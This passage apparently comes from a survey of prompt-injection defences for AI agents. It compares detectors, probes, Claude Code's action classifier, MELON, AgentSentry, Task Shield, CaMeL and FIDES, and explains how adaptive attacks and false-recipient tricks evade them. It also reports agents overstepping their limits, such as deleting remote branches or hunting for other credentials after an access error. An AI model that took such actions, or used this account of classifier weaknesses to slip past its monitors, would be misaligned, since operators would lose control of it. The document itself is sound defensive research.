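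Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found a related problem in linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Developers usually train and test these probes on runs that contain an attack, and take the harmless examples from other moments in the same runs. The injected and harmless examples therefore differ in length and position in the conversation. A classifier given only seven numbers describing position and length ranked an injected example above a harmless one 91–98% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

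Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with the same moment in a clean run of the same task. They also tested harmless notices formatted like the attack. In applications from the training data, ordinary probes wrongly flagged a median of 80% of the clean moments and 98% of the notices across six open models. Adding such examples to the training data and using a slightly different classifier reduced these figures to 17% and 11%, with most of the improvement coming from the added data.

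The improved probes also raised few false alarms in new applications, but they caught only 58% of the attacks written as plain text, compared with 95% for the ordinary probes. Choosing a threshold for a new application was also difficult. A simple text classifier trained on the improved data caught 87% of successful attacks when Kale and Vishwanath set its threshold on harmless traffic from the new application, but only 38% when they used a threshold from the training applications. Liu's method avoids this loss by choosing a new threshold for each test set.

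Other tests had similar results. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) trained classifiers on 18 datasets, leaving out one at a time. According to Liu's summary, the classifiers were worse at separating malicious from harmless text in the omitted dataset than in held-out examples from the datasets they were trained on. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested command-line agents that encounter planted text in files, settings and program output. On a set of cases with high attack success, classifiers designed for chat safety left the attack success rate at about 44%. A stricter instruction to the agent's own model reduced the rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, although its effect on the agents' usefulness varied between models.

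### Attacks without a recognisable instruction

An attack's goal also affects how easy it is to detect. Some BIPIA instructions ask a model to do a harmless task unrelated to the user's. PIGuard, which was trained on BIPIA, caught 93% of these. The next best detector caught 39%, and every other detector and judge in Liu's breakdown caught at most 20%. A judge that was also asked about changes to the answer might catch more, but it would probably raise more false alarms too.

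A prompt injection may contain no instruction. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) counts planted text as an injection if it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. In one of the paper's 90 test cases, a user asks an agent to settle a refund dispute according to the shop's order record, and the buyer's evidence misstates the amount. The buyer can demand a larger refund or assert that the shop has already authorised one. Either version can lead to the same overpayment, but only the demand resembles the attacks in most benchmarks.

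The DRIFT defence includes a component that uses a language model to remove instructions that conflict with the user's request. In tests with two agent models, it completely removed 78–85% of the attacks that set a new objective, but only 26–34% of those that misstated facts or misinterpreted a record. Averaged over five models, it reduced the success rate of attacks that set a new objective from 15.0% to 2.4%, but reduced the success rate of false claims about the current situation only from 18.6% to 12.1%. The difference persisted when researchers reworded the attacks to make them harder to detect, so it did not depend on a few telltale phrases.

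Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, found the same weakness in real documents. They searched 196,682 resumes from the recruitment company hireEZ for text that applicants had hidden from human readers. About 1% contained such text, and in more than 90% of those cases it consisted of job-related keywords, such as skills or experience, with no explicit instruction. Some applicants were already hiding keywords in 2019, before language models screened resumes.

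The test set for existing detectors contained 100 resumes with hidden text and 9,900 without. Recall is another name for the true positive rate (TPR), and precision is the share of alarms that are correct.

| Detector | Recall | Precision | Average time per resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 7.0% | 58.3% | 0.79 s |
| Prompt Guard | 5.0% | 45.5% | 0.03 s |
| DataSentinel | 87.0% | 0.9% | 1.14 s |

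Prompt Guard caught only five of the 100 altered resumes, though it rarely flagged a harmless one, with six false alarms. DataSentinel caught 87, but it did so by flagging almost every resume it received. It had raised almost no false alarms in its developers' own tests, and the difference is another sign that results depend heavily on the type of input.

A hidden list of skills reads like any other, so the words alone cannot reveal it. The researchers' own detectors check the appearance of the page instead. One looks for tiny or nearly invisible text and passes suspicious passages to a language model. The researchers estimate that 86.1% of this detector's alarms are correct. However, they had used it and another of their detectors to select the 100 altered resumes, so the test could not include any that those detectors had missed. An attack written in ordinary visible text would also leave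 no visual clue.

### Current models on real web pages

Liu's judges were small models from 2024. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger models on web pages. Its benchmark contains 38,675 pairs of pages, of which 32,187 use injections that a deployed browsing agent encountered between September 2025 and September 2026. The researchers kept each injection unchanged but rewrote the surrounding page to protect privacy. The pages in each pair differ only in whether the injection is present, so a detector cannot succeed by recognising the subject or style of suspicious pages.

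The table shows results for pages in HTML, the code a browser uses to build a page. Half of the test pages contained an injection, so the TPR can be calculated from the published accuracy and FPR.

| Detector | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard, a small trained detector | 1.4% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.0% | 80% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 14.3% | 97% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.0% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.3% | 99% |
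| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 11% |

The large general models found most injections, but all except Opus 5.5 also flagged many clean pages. Greater capability has therefore not removed the trade-off Liu observed, at least with the single detection prompt the researchers used. BrowseSafe-Guard found about as many injections as the most sensitive general models but raised far fewer false alarms. It cost about $0.18 per thousand pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the frontier models.

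BrowseSafe-Guard had an advantage, however, because its developers trained it on 29,500 pairs from the same collection, much as PIGuard's developers trained PIGuard on BIPIA. BrowseSafe-Guard's developers did not report how it performs on an agent's other tool outputs. The way they assembled the collection also favours detectors in general, because the test omits attacks that the process failed to recognise. A classifier and a list of typical phrases selected the candidate pages, and three language models, including GPT-5.5, then voted on whether each page contained an injection.

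Results also depended on the format in which the software presented a page. BrowseSafe-Guard's false positive rate rose from 1.4% on HTML to 7.4% on Markdown, a simpler text format, with the same page and injection. The open model GPT-OSS 20B caught 73.7% of attacks in its best format and 87.7% when an alarm in any of three formats counted as a detection, but combining formats also combines their false alarms.

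Chen and colleagues also used fifteen of the models as agents. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model flagged the page when asked separately whether it contained one. This result supports running a judge as a separate step, even with the same model, if the operator can tolerate its false alarms.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

How often a detector's alarms are correct depends on its error rates and on how common attacks are. If π is the share of tool outputs that are malicious, the share of correct alarms is

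precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR).

Suppose that 1 output in 1,000 is malicious. Horizon-Labs, the best detector in Liu's AgentDojo test, had a TPR of 82.2% at an FPR of 1%, which gives

0.001 × 0.822 / (0.001 × 0.822 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.076.

At an assumed prevalence of 1 in 1,000, only about 7.6% of the detector's alarms would be correct. Measured rates vary widely. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 per million. The next table shows how precision would change with prevalence if the detector's error rates stayed the same.

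| Malicious share of outputs | Basis | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Approximate rate in the resume study | 45% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Assumption | 7.6% |
| 8 in 1,000,000 | Rate in the web study | 0.07% |

Neither measured rate applies directly to an agent. Khodayari and colleagues searched for known phrases, so they missed attacks with other wording. Agents also do not visit web pages at random, and an attacker may target a particular inbox or shared folder, where the rate could be much higher than on the web as a whole.

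False alarms also accumulate over a task. With an FPR of 1% and independent errors, the probability of at least one false alarm in ten harmless outputs is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. AgentDojo's tasks have about 3.5 outputs on average, and PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the harmless outputs. If errors were independent, about 70% of tasks of that length would have at least one false alarm, but Liu observed 59.8%. Similar outputs probably trigger the same mistake repeatedly within a task, and tasks with few outputs also lower the figure. The calculation is therefore a useful approximation, but it can overstate the number of interrupted tasks.

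An operator could choose a stricter threshold, but the FPR would have to be about 0.08%, or one false alarm in roughly 1,200 harmless outputs, for half of the alarms to be correct at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 and a TPR of 82.2%. Liu's test sets are too small to confirm such a rate. Horizon-Labs flagged none of the 339 clean AgentDojo outputs at its default threshold, but even if the outputs were independent, that result would be compatible with a true FPR of up to about 0.9%. On the larger τ-bench set, its FPR was 0.7%.

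Low precision matters less if an alarm only triggers a second, more careful check. Kale and Vishwanath estimated how much computation the second check would need, assuming that 1% of outputs are malicious and that each check takes one second. At the default threshold and in familiar applications, an ordinary probe would send a median of 315,000 of every million outputs to the second check, which would take about 88 hours of computation. Their improved probe would send 74,000, which would take about 21 hours. They also assumed that the second check catches every attack it receives, but the results for large models do not support this.

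### Attackers who know the detector

Detection rates on fixed attacks are only upper bounds, because adaptive attacks can succeed at high rates. Nasr and colleagues found this with twelve published defences, including four detectors that classify text: Protect AI's detector, Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. An automated search that received each detector's score and verdict as feedback had a success rate of 71% against PIGuard and more than 90% against each of the other three.

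Many of the successful texts were not openly harmful and did not obviously try to override the user's request. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the detectors could not have caught them without flagging far more harmless text. The automated search is a demanding test because a real attacker may not have access to a detector's scores. But human participants in a competition also produced hundreds of successful attacks on the detectors, and combining several safeguards did not stop them.

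DataSentinel's results against adaptive attacks varied greatly with who designed the attacks. Its developers' adaptive attacks seldom evaded it on most tasks, but Nasr and colleagues used a different method and evaded it every time. The attacked model then performed the attacker's task about as well as it would have without a defence. The secret key did not help, because the successful texts changed the meaning of the user's task while the detection model still repeated the key.

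Chen and colleagues found a similar gap when they attacked agents instead of detectors. The original injections in their collection succeeded on 0.5–4.0% of 1,024 tasks, depending on the agent's model. When an automated attacker could revise each injection up to 63 times in response to the agent's behaviour, the success rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and 79–95% against the other five models.

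Fixed tests can still show how well detectors catch injections from attackers who reuse common texts. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections they confirmed, although they searched for known phrases, which made them more likely to find repetitive attacks. Nasr and colleagues consider detectors useful as one part of a broader defence because they block unsophisticated attacks with little overhead.

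## Checking the agent's actions against the user's request

An action check can block Emma's unwanted email without detecting the planted sentence, because her request did not call for any email. But the check has to infer what the user authorised, and users rarely state this explicitly.

### Which calls Claude Code checks

The classifier that approves actions in Claude Code's auto mode is a general language model with detailed instructions. When the mode launched on 24 March 2026, the model was Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Simon Willison's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). In August, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on individual and team plans would start in this mode. A later version extended this default to every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

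The check is meant to stop dangerous actions whatever their cause. An agent may go beyond what the user wanted, misjudge an action's effects, follow planted instructions or pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic tuned the classifier to the first two causes because it had examples of them from internal testing. In one, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a codebase, and the agent issued a command to delete branches from the remote server. In another, an agent hit an access error and began searching for other credentials.

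Claude Code sorts each proposed call into one of three groups:

1. It allows tools that cannot change anything, such as those that read or search files, and calls that the user's own rules permit.
2. It allows edits to files inside the project folder, because the user can review them later through version control.
3. It sends everything else to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, external tools, new subagents and changes to files outside the project.

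Auto mode suspends any user rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, because the most dangerous commands would otherwise skip the check. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking for approval, and Anthropic considers nearly all of these rules equivalent to allowing any command.

An edit in the second group can still cause harm if the agent later runs the file. The classifier's instructions therefore require it to evaluate what a script would do as well as the command that starts it.

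### What the classifier receives

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes tool outputs and everything the agent writes in prose, including its reasoning and its descriptions of the calls.

Removing tool outputs from the classifier's input is its main protection against prompt injection, because planted text then cannot reach it directly. Suppose text in a file causes the agent to try to send stored passwords to an outside server. The classifier does not receive the file, but it receives the call and the user's messages, which contain no request to send passwords anywhere. Planted text can still reach the classifier indirectly, by influencing the arguments the agent writes for its calls.

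Removing the agent's prose from the classifier's input prevents that prose from causing a bad decision, for example through a statement that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's messages and the tool outputs made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. A version that received only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions the user had clearly requested.

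With this design, the classifier cannot see where the agent got the details of an action. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier cannot tell whether the number came from a list of the user's jobs or the agent made it up. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, measured the effect with nine models and a common checking procedure. Even when the request stated whose jobs the agent could cancel, the models approved 60% of the cancellations that broke this limit. When they also received the earlier tool outputs, which could show who owned each job, they approved only 4%. None of these outputs contained planted text, so the experiment did not measure the risk of prompt injection from including them.

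Anthropic has since restored some context in a narrower form. The classifier now receives the destination's status (public, private or trusted) before the agent uploads code, and the current state of the repository before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work.

The classifier's instructions contain three lists that users can edit. One names trusted systems and by default contains only the current code repository. Another contains more than twenty kinds of action to block, and the third contains exceptions. The classifier compares the action with the block list and the exceptions, then assesses what the user intended. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and a question such as "can we fix this?" does not count as permission. Later versions also include actions the classifier should never approve, such as sending code or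 secrets to an outside party. To run one of these, the user must leave auto mode or issue the command themselves.

### Two stages and their errors

In the first stage, the model answers only yes or no, with an instruction to block when in doubt. If it does not flag the call, the call runs. If it does, the model receives the same input again, but with a final instruction to reason carefully before deciding. The second stage takes relatively little extra computation because it runs only on flagged calls and can reuse most of the computation from the first.

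Anthropic published these results in March 2026.

| Test set | What the rate counts | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless calls blocked (FPR) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data thefts | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms, but it also overturns some correct alarms and cannot catch anything the first stage missed. The 17% miss rate is about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%.

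The overeager actions come from sessions in which an employee refused an action or someone flagged it afterwards. No attacker was involved, so they are not prompt injections. The synthetic thefts, such as an upload of sensitive data to an outside server, are closer to what an injection might cause, and many of them disguise the data. But Anthropic generated these actions directly instead of planting text for an agent to read, so the results don't show how often an attacker could steer an agent towards an action that looks authorised.

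In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had approved. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change does not authorise overwriting the shared history. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of these attacks to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more context. Apollo then tested it again on others that Anthropic had not received. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed the attacks to expose the classifier's weaknesses, so these figures are not comparable with those from March.

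### What happens after a denial

When the classifier blocks a call, Claude Code returns the reason to the agent as a tool output, tells it to find a safer approach and not to work around the block, and lets the task continue. After three denials in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user how to proceed, or ends the program if the agent is running unattended.

This arrangement makes false alarms tolerable in long sessions. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 100 harmless calls has about a one in three chance of at least one false block, if errors are independent, and the agent usually needs only one retry after each. Retries also give a misled agent more chances to find a harmful call that the classifier accepts, so the number of denials is limited.

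When the main agent delegates work to a subagent, the assignment takes the place of the user's message in the subagent's session, so anything in it would look authorised there. The classifier therefore checks the assignment before the subagent starts, while it can still compare the assignment with what the user wrote.

### Comparison with human approval

The classifier replaces a human reviewer who may have stopped paying attention. By August 2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate alone does not prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they review occasional, substantial decisions more carefully than frequent small ones.

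Anthropic tested this approval fatigue in an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's decision. None of the dangerous commands ran. The classifier also judged the same commands.

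| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 13.6% of the commands, and the classifier blocked 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped only six more commands than the classifier alone. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate did not change with session length.

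The study's design favoured the classifier in several ways, though the gap is too large to dismiss. The testers had no code of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Every command was clearly dangerous, whereas the classifier's known weakness is judging whether a user has consented to something. The comparison also gives no false-alarm rate for the classifier. Anthropic commissioned and published the study in support of its own product, and its article does not name the vendor or list the commands. The result applies to habitual approval, and Anthropic still recommends personally reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems.

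Data from real use support the same conclusion, but more weakly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A language model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

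### Requests that leave the limits unclear

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent evaluation of auto mode, found that the classifier missed far more unauthorised actions when the user's request was ambiguous about what the agent was allowed to do.

Yang and colleagues used the same 128 tasks to investigate why checkers approve actions that go beyond the user's request, testing newer versions of Claude Code and two other coding agents, Codex and Qwen Code. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The benchmark's reference answer permits deleting only the user's own files, but an agent proposed deleting a colleague's, and the checker approved. The researchers recorded such actions and resubmitted them to the checker after adding a sentence to the request that stated the limits.

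| Product | Unauthorised actions approved: original request | Limits stated | Authorised actions blocked: original request | Limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in any earlier tool output. No checker could have inferred those rules reliably, though a cautious one could have asked the user. More capable models did not solve the problem. When the researchers substituted Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code's checker, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the model refused to answer in the second stage and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. False blocks rose from 23 to 134 of the 224 harmless actions in a separate set of injection tests.

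Stating the limits also changed what the agents did. In 384 new runs, none of the three agents proposed an unauthorised action. But the researchers had taken the limits from the benchmark's answers, and real users would probably state their limits less completely.

Some errors remained even with clear limits. Codex's checker rates how well the user's request authorises an action and how risky the action is. In one run, it approved 16 of 30 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, usually because it judged the effects to be small or reversible.

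These results concern misunderstandings, not attacks. The injection tests produced no unauthorised actions for the checkers to judge. However, open-ended requests do help attackers, because more actions can pass as part of the task. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates its own attacks, tested an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash agent on banking tasks. Attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action to the agent and 13.9% when the user specified the task fully.

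### Running the agent again without the user's task

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the agent would propose the same call if it had never received the user's request. A call that serves the user should depend on that request, so one that appears without it is likely to have come from planted text. The test does not require working out what the user authorised.

1. Before a proposed call runs, MELON gives the same model all the tool outputs so far, with a neutral task in place of the user's. The neutral task is to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it.
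2. It stores every tool call that the model proposes in this masked run.
3. It converts the agent's real call and the stored calls into embeddings and measures how similar they are. If any similarity exceeds 0.8, it stops the agent.

In the example of Emma's calendar, the masked run doesn't include the question about appointments. If it still proposes an email to the same address as the real run, the calendar text must have prompted the email. MELON keeps the masked run's calls from earlier steps because that run can start on the attacker's task immediately, while the real run may finish the user's task first. For emails, MELON compares only the recipients, since the wording may vary between runs.

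In AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o and four fixed attacks, MELON reduced the average attack success rate from 16.06% to 0.24%. It also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack from 80% to 68%. Combining MELON with repeating the user's request in the prompt raised that share to 76%, with an attack success rate of 0.32%.

MELON raised a false alarm in 9 of 97 harmless tasks, a false positive rate of 9.28%. In all nine, the user had told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues regard these cases as real security risks. Their view is partly justified, because the agent cannot tell a legitimate item on the list from one an attacker added, but a user who wants the list done would still see the task fail.

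The masked run roughly doubles the cost of model calls, but it less than doubles the response time because it can run in parallel with the real run.

Of 66 attacks that evaded MELON across three models, 73% achieved their goal through the agent's answer to the user, for example by recommending an expensive purchase. MELON compares only tool calls, so it cannot detect these attacks. In another 15%, the real run reused information it had already retrieved, but the masked run requested it again, so their tool calls did not match.

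The researchers also derive an error bound for a version that uses n different neutral tasks and averages the similarity scores. If harmless calls have an expected similarity μ below the threshold θ, then

probability of a false alarm ≤ exp(−2n(θ − μ)²).

With μ = 0.3, θ = 0.5 and n = 100, the bound is exp(−8), or about 0.03%. A matching bound covers missed attacks whose expected similarity is above the threshold. Both bounds require the n results to be independent, which is doubtful when one model reads the same tool outputs each time. An adaptive attacker would also try to push the expected similarity below the threshold, and the second bound would not apply if this succeeded. A hundred additional runs per step would also take a lot of compute.

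### Running the agent again without the suspect text

A harmless call can also appear in MELON's masked run if the tool output happens to suggest it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, therefore add a comparison that keeps the user's request and removes the suspect text. After each tool output, AgentSentry can compare four versions of the agent's next step, none of which takes effect:

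| | Original tool output | Cleaned tool output |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | What the agent would do now | What it would do without the suspect passages |
| Fixed test question | What the suspect passages call for | Whether that action disappears |

The test question asks the model whether the tool output tries to control the agent, and if so, to quote the passages and name the action they call for. AgentSentry deletes the quoted passages to produce the cleaned version. Let p(original) and p(cleaned) be the shares of runs with the user's request that propose the pending action. The main score is

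S = p(original) − p(cleaned).

With one run per version, S is 1 if the action disappears after cleaning and 0 if it remains. AgentSentry raises an alarm if S is positive and the action found with the test question also disappears. Other rules cover influence that builds up over three steps or takes effect later. After an alarm, the agent continues from the cleaned text.

In one test, a user asked for a lunch appointment, and a calendar entry contained instructions to forward the user's unread email to an attacker. The test question exposed these instructions at the first step, but AgentSentry let the agent look up a contact and then create the lunch event because the agent still proposed both actions after cleaning. At the third step, the agent proposed reading the unread email. It no longer proposed this after cleaning, so AgentSentry blocked the action, and the user still got the appointment.

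In the office tasks, agents running on Qwen3-Max completed 92% of the users' tasks under attack when AgentSentry continued the task after each alarm, compared with 55% when it stopped. No attack succeeded in either case.

Across all four AgentDojo settings, Zhang and colleagues observed no successful attacks in 949 cases for each of three models. This is compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.39% on attacks of the same kinds. The false positive rate was 2.06–5.15%, depending on the model. The check increased the average time for harmless tasks from 17 to 38 seconds, with 1.8 times as many model calls and 2.5 times as many tokens. Attacked tasks took 50 seconds with the check and 26 without it.

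AgentSentry gave weaker protection on longer tasks, in which planted text took effect after a delay, passed through the agent's memory or arrived in several pieces. In these tests, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded, and AgentSentry interfered with 9 of 96 harmless tasks.

### Checking whether each step serves the user's goal

Task Shield (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024, *The Task Shield*) asks a language model whether each step helps the user. It extracts every instruction from the user's messages, the agent's messages and tool calls, and the tool outputs. The user's instructions form a list of goals. The model scores every other instruction from 0 to 1 for its contribution to each goal. Task Shield then adds up each instruction's scores and treats the instruction as misaligned if the total is zero.

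Task Shield blocks misaligned tool calls and reminds the agent of the user's goals. If a tool output contains a misaligned instruction, the agent receives the output with a warning. An intermediate step, such as checking which rooms are free before booking one, scores well because it contributes to the goal. But the threshold of zero is lenient, since any call with a positive score passes. The method also has trouble with open-ended requests. If a user asks the agent to complete a to-do list, every item appears to serve that goal, including one an attacker added.

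On GPT-4o, Task Shield reduced the success rate of the strongest of three fixed attacks from 47.69% to 2.07%. Under this attack, the agent completed 69.79% of users' tasks with Task Shield and 50.08% without it. Jia and colleagues report no running time or price, but each message requires additional model queries for extraction and scoring. The cost of these queries limited their tests to one benchmark and one family of models. They expect Task Shield to be vulnerable to adaptive attacks, because the scoring model reads text that an attacker may have written.

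AlignmentCheck, the part of LlamaFirewall that monitors an agent's behaviour, examines the agent's reasoning for signs of prompt injection or a change of goal. Anthropic withholds this reasoning from its classifier. Reasoning can reveal a bad intention before any harmful call, but a misled agent may also write a convincing justification. A check on actions can catch an agent whose reasoning looks harmless, so the two approaches can complement each other. Meta describes AlignmentCheck as experimental but more effective against indirect injection in general scenarios than earlier proposals. It requires extra computation because a language model must read the agent's reasoning as the task proceeds.

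### Results on the same attacks

The original tests of these methods used different attacks and versions of AgentDojo, but AgentSentry's developers ran three of them on the same cases. The table shows the results with GPT-4o, averaged over three kinds of fixed attack.

| Defence | Attack success rate | User tasks completed under attack | Harmless tasks disrupted (FPR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.2% | 50.4% | 0.0% |
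| MELON | 1.0% | 30.3% | 23.7% |
| Task Shield | 4.9% | 53.1% | 22.7% |
| AgentSentry | 0.0% | 74.1% | 2.1% |

All three methods stopped most attacks, but MELON and Task Shield disrupted more than a fifth of harmless tasks. MELON's false positive rate was more than twice the figure its developers reported. Researchers may not configure competing methods as well as their own, so the ranking needs independent confirmation. These rates are also per task, whereas Anthropic's 0.4% is per tool call.

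AgentSentry's developers also modified attacks to exploit how their method works. Nineteen of these succeeded against an undefended agent, and two of those also succeeded against AgentSentry. In both, the attacker supplied a false recipient as ordinary data, a tactic that also defeats tool-result parsing. A check that compares the type of action with the request would approve the resulting tool call, because only the source of the address was wrong.

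## Preventing harm by design, compared with detecting attacks

The software around an agent can block a false recipient by recording that the address came from an outsider's email and refusing to send anything to addresses from such sources. This is design-time prevention, which does not depend on anyone recognising the attack.

Suppose Emma asks her agent to summarise her three latest emails and send the summary to her manager. In one of the emails, an outsider asks the reader to forward a budget file to an outside address. A detector would have to determine whether this is an attack, which is difficult because colleagues and clients routinely send each other such requests. CaMeL, FIDES and Progent instead limit what the email can make the agent do, whether or not it is an attack.

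### Reference monitors

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces these designs to computer security research of the 1970s. The central idea is the reference monitor, which J. P. Anderson described in a 1972 study for the US Air Force. A reference monitor checks every access to a protected resource against a policy. Programs must not be able to bypass or alter it, and it must be small enough for people to verify.

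In an agent, the monitor sits between the model and the tools. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes one called ARM, which is the only route from the model to the tool server. It runs in a separate process that the agent cannot modify, and it passes each call through four layers of fixed rules. Any layer can block the call.

Ensuring that an agent cannot bypass its monitor can be difficult. *Kairos* (2026) points out that a monitor that watches only an agent's declared tools relies on the agent having no other way to act. An agent that writes and runs its own scripts may break that assumption. Kairos therefore monitors the boundary of the isolated environment in which the agent runs, where the effects of scripts and tool calls appear in the same form.

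The monitor also needs a policy. One common principle is least privilege, which gives a program only the permissions its task requires. Another, from Kenneth Biba's work on data integrity in the 1970s, is that reading untrusted data lowers the reader's level of trust, so the reader can no longer authorise important actions. Under this rule, a model that had read the outsider's email could not forward the budget file. But it could not send Emma's summary either, and much of the design of FIDES is meant to avoid blocking legitimate actions like this one.

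*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a formal way to judge a monitor by comparing two agents that follow the same plan under it. Only one agent's model can depart from the plan by making extra calls, as it might after reading planted text. The comparison separates harm caused by an injection from harm that the plan would have allowed anyway.

### CaMeL: a plan made before reading

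CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and other researchers introduced in 2025, turns the user's request into a program before the agent reads any untrusted data. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, describe the result as static code that runs under strict controls on the flow of information. For Emma's request, the program would have three steps:

1. Fetch the three latest emails.
2. Summarise them.
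3. Send the summary to the manager.

The outsider's text arrives during the first step, after the program has been fully written. It can affect the summary but cannot add a step that forwards the budget file.

A fixed plan does not protect the values that the program uses. If Emma had asked the agent to send the budget file to an address given in an email, whoever wrote the email could choose the recipient without changing the plan. CaMeL therefore gives each value a tag, called a capability, that records where the value came from and who may read it. An interpreter runs the program and checks these tags against a policy before each tool call. If the policy does not accept a recipient taken from an email, CaMeL can ask Emma to confirm the address.

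Within CaMeL's threat model, untrusted text cannot change the planned steps, and a value reaches a tool only if the policy accepts its source and readers. This guarantee holds only if the tags and policies are correct and the user's request is trustworthy. Narisetty and colleagues note that the request is not trustworthy if someone tricks the user into pasting an attacker's text into it.

CaMeL's developers also demonstrated gaps in the guarantee by building two working side channels, which reveal private information indirectly through the program's behaviour. One uses an error that the attacker can trigger.

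According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. Developers also have to rewrite the agent to run on CaMeL's interpreter.

CaMeL lost only seven percentage points on AgentDojo because most of that benchmark's tasks are predictable. If Emma asked the agent to do whatever a colleague's email requested, no one could write the complete program before reading the email. Li and colleagues found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan in this way. All 60 tasks in their own benchmark, AgentDyn, require it, and CaMeL completed far fewer of them than an undefended agent did.

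### FIDES: labels on data

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES, a system from Microsoft that lets the model choose each step as the task proceeds. It attaches two labels to every piece of data. The integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists the people who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any part is untrusted. Only people who may read every part may read the result:

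readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

Before each tool call, fixed code applies rules based on these labels. One rule allows a consequential action, such as forwarding a file, only if the choice of action and its arguments come from trusted data. Another, a confidentiality rule, allows the agent to send data only if every recipient is permitted to read it. This second rule limits what a successful injection can leak, but does not prevent injection by itself.

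If the three emails entered the main model's prompt, everything the model did afterwards would count as untrusted, including sending Emma's summary. FIDES avoids this by storing the email text in a variable and showing the main model only the variable's name. A second model without tools, the quarantined model, reads the text and writes the summary into another variable. The main model then passes that variable to the email tool, with the manager as the recipient. The request to forward the budget file therefore reaches only the quarantined model, which has no tool for forwarding it. The policy must allow untrusted text in the message body but require a trusted recipient.

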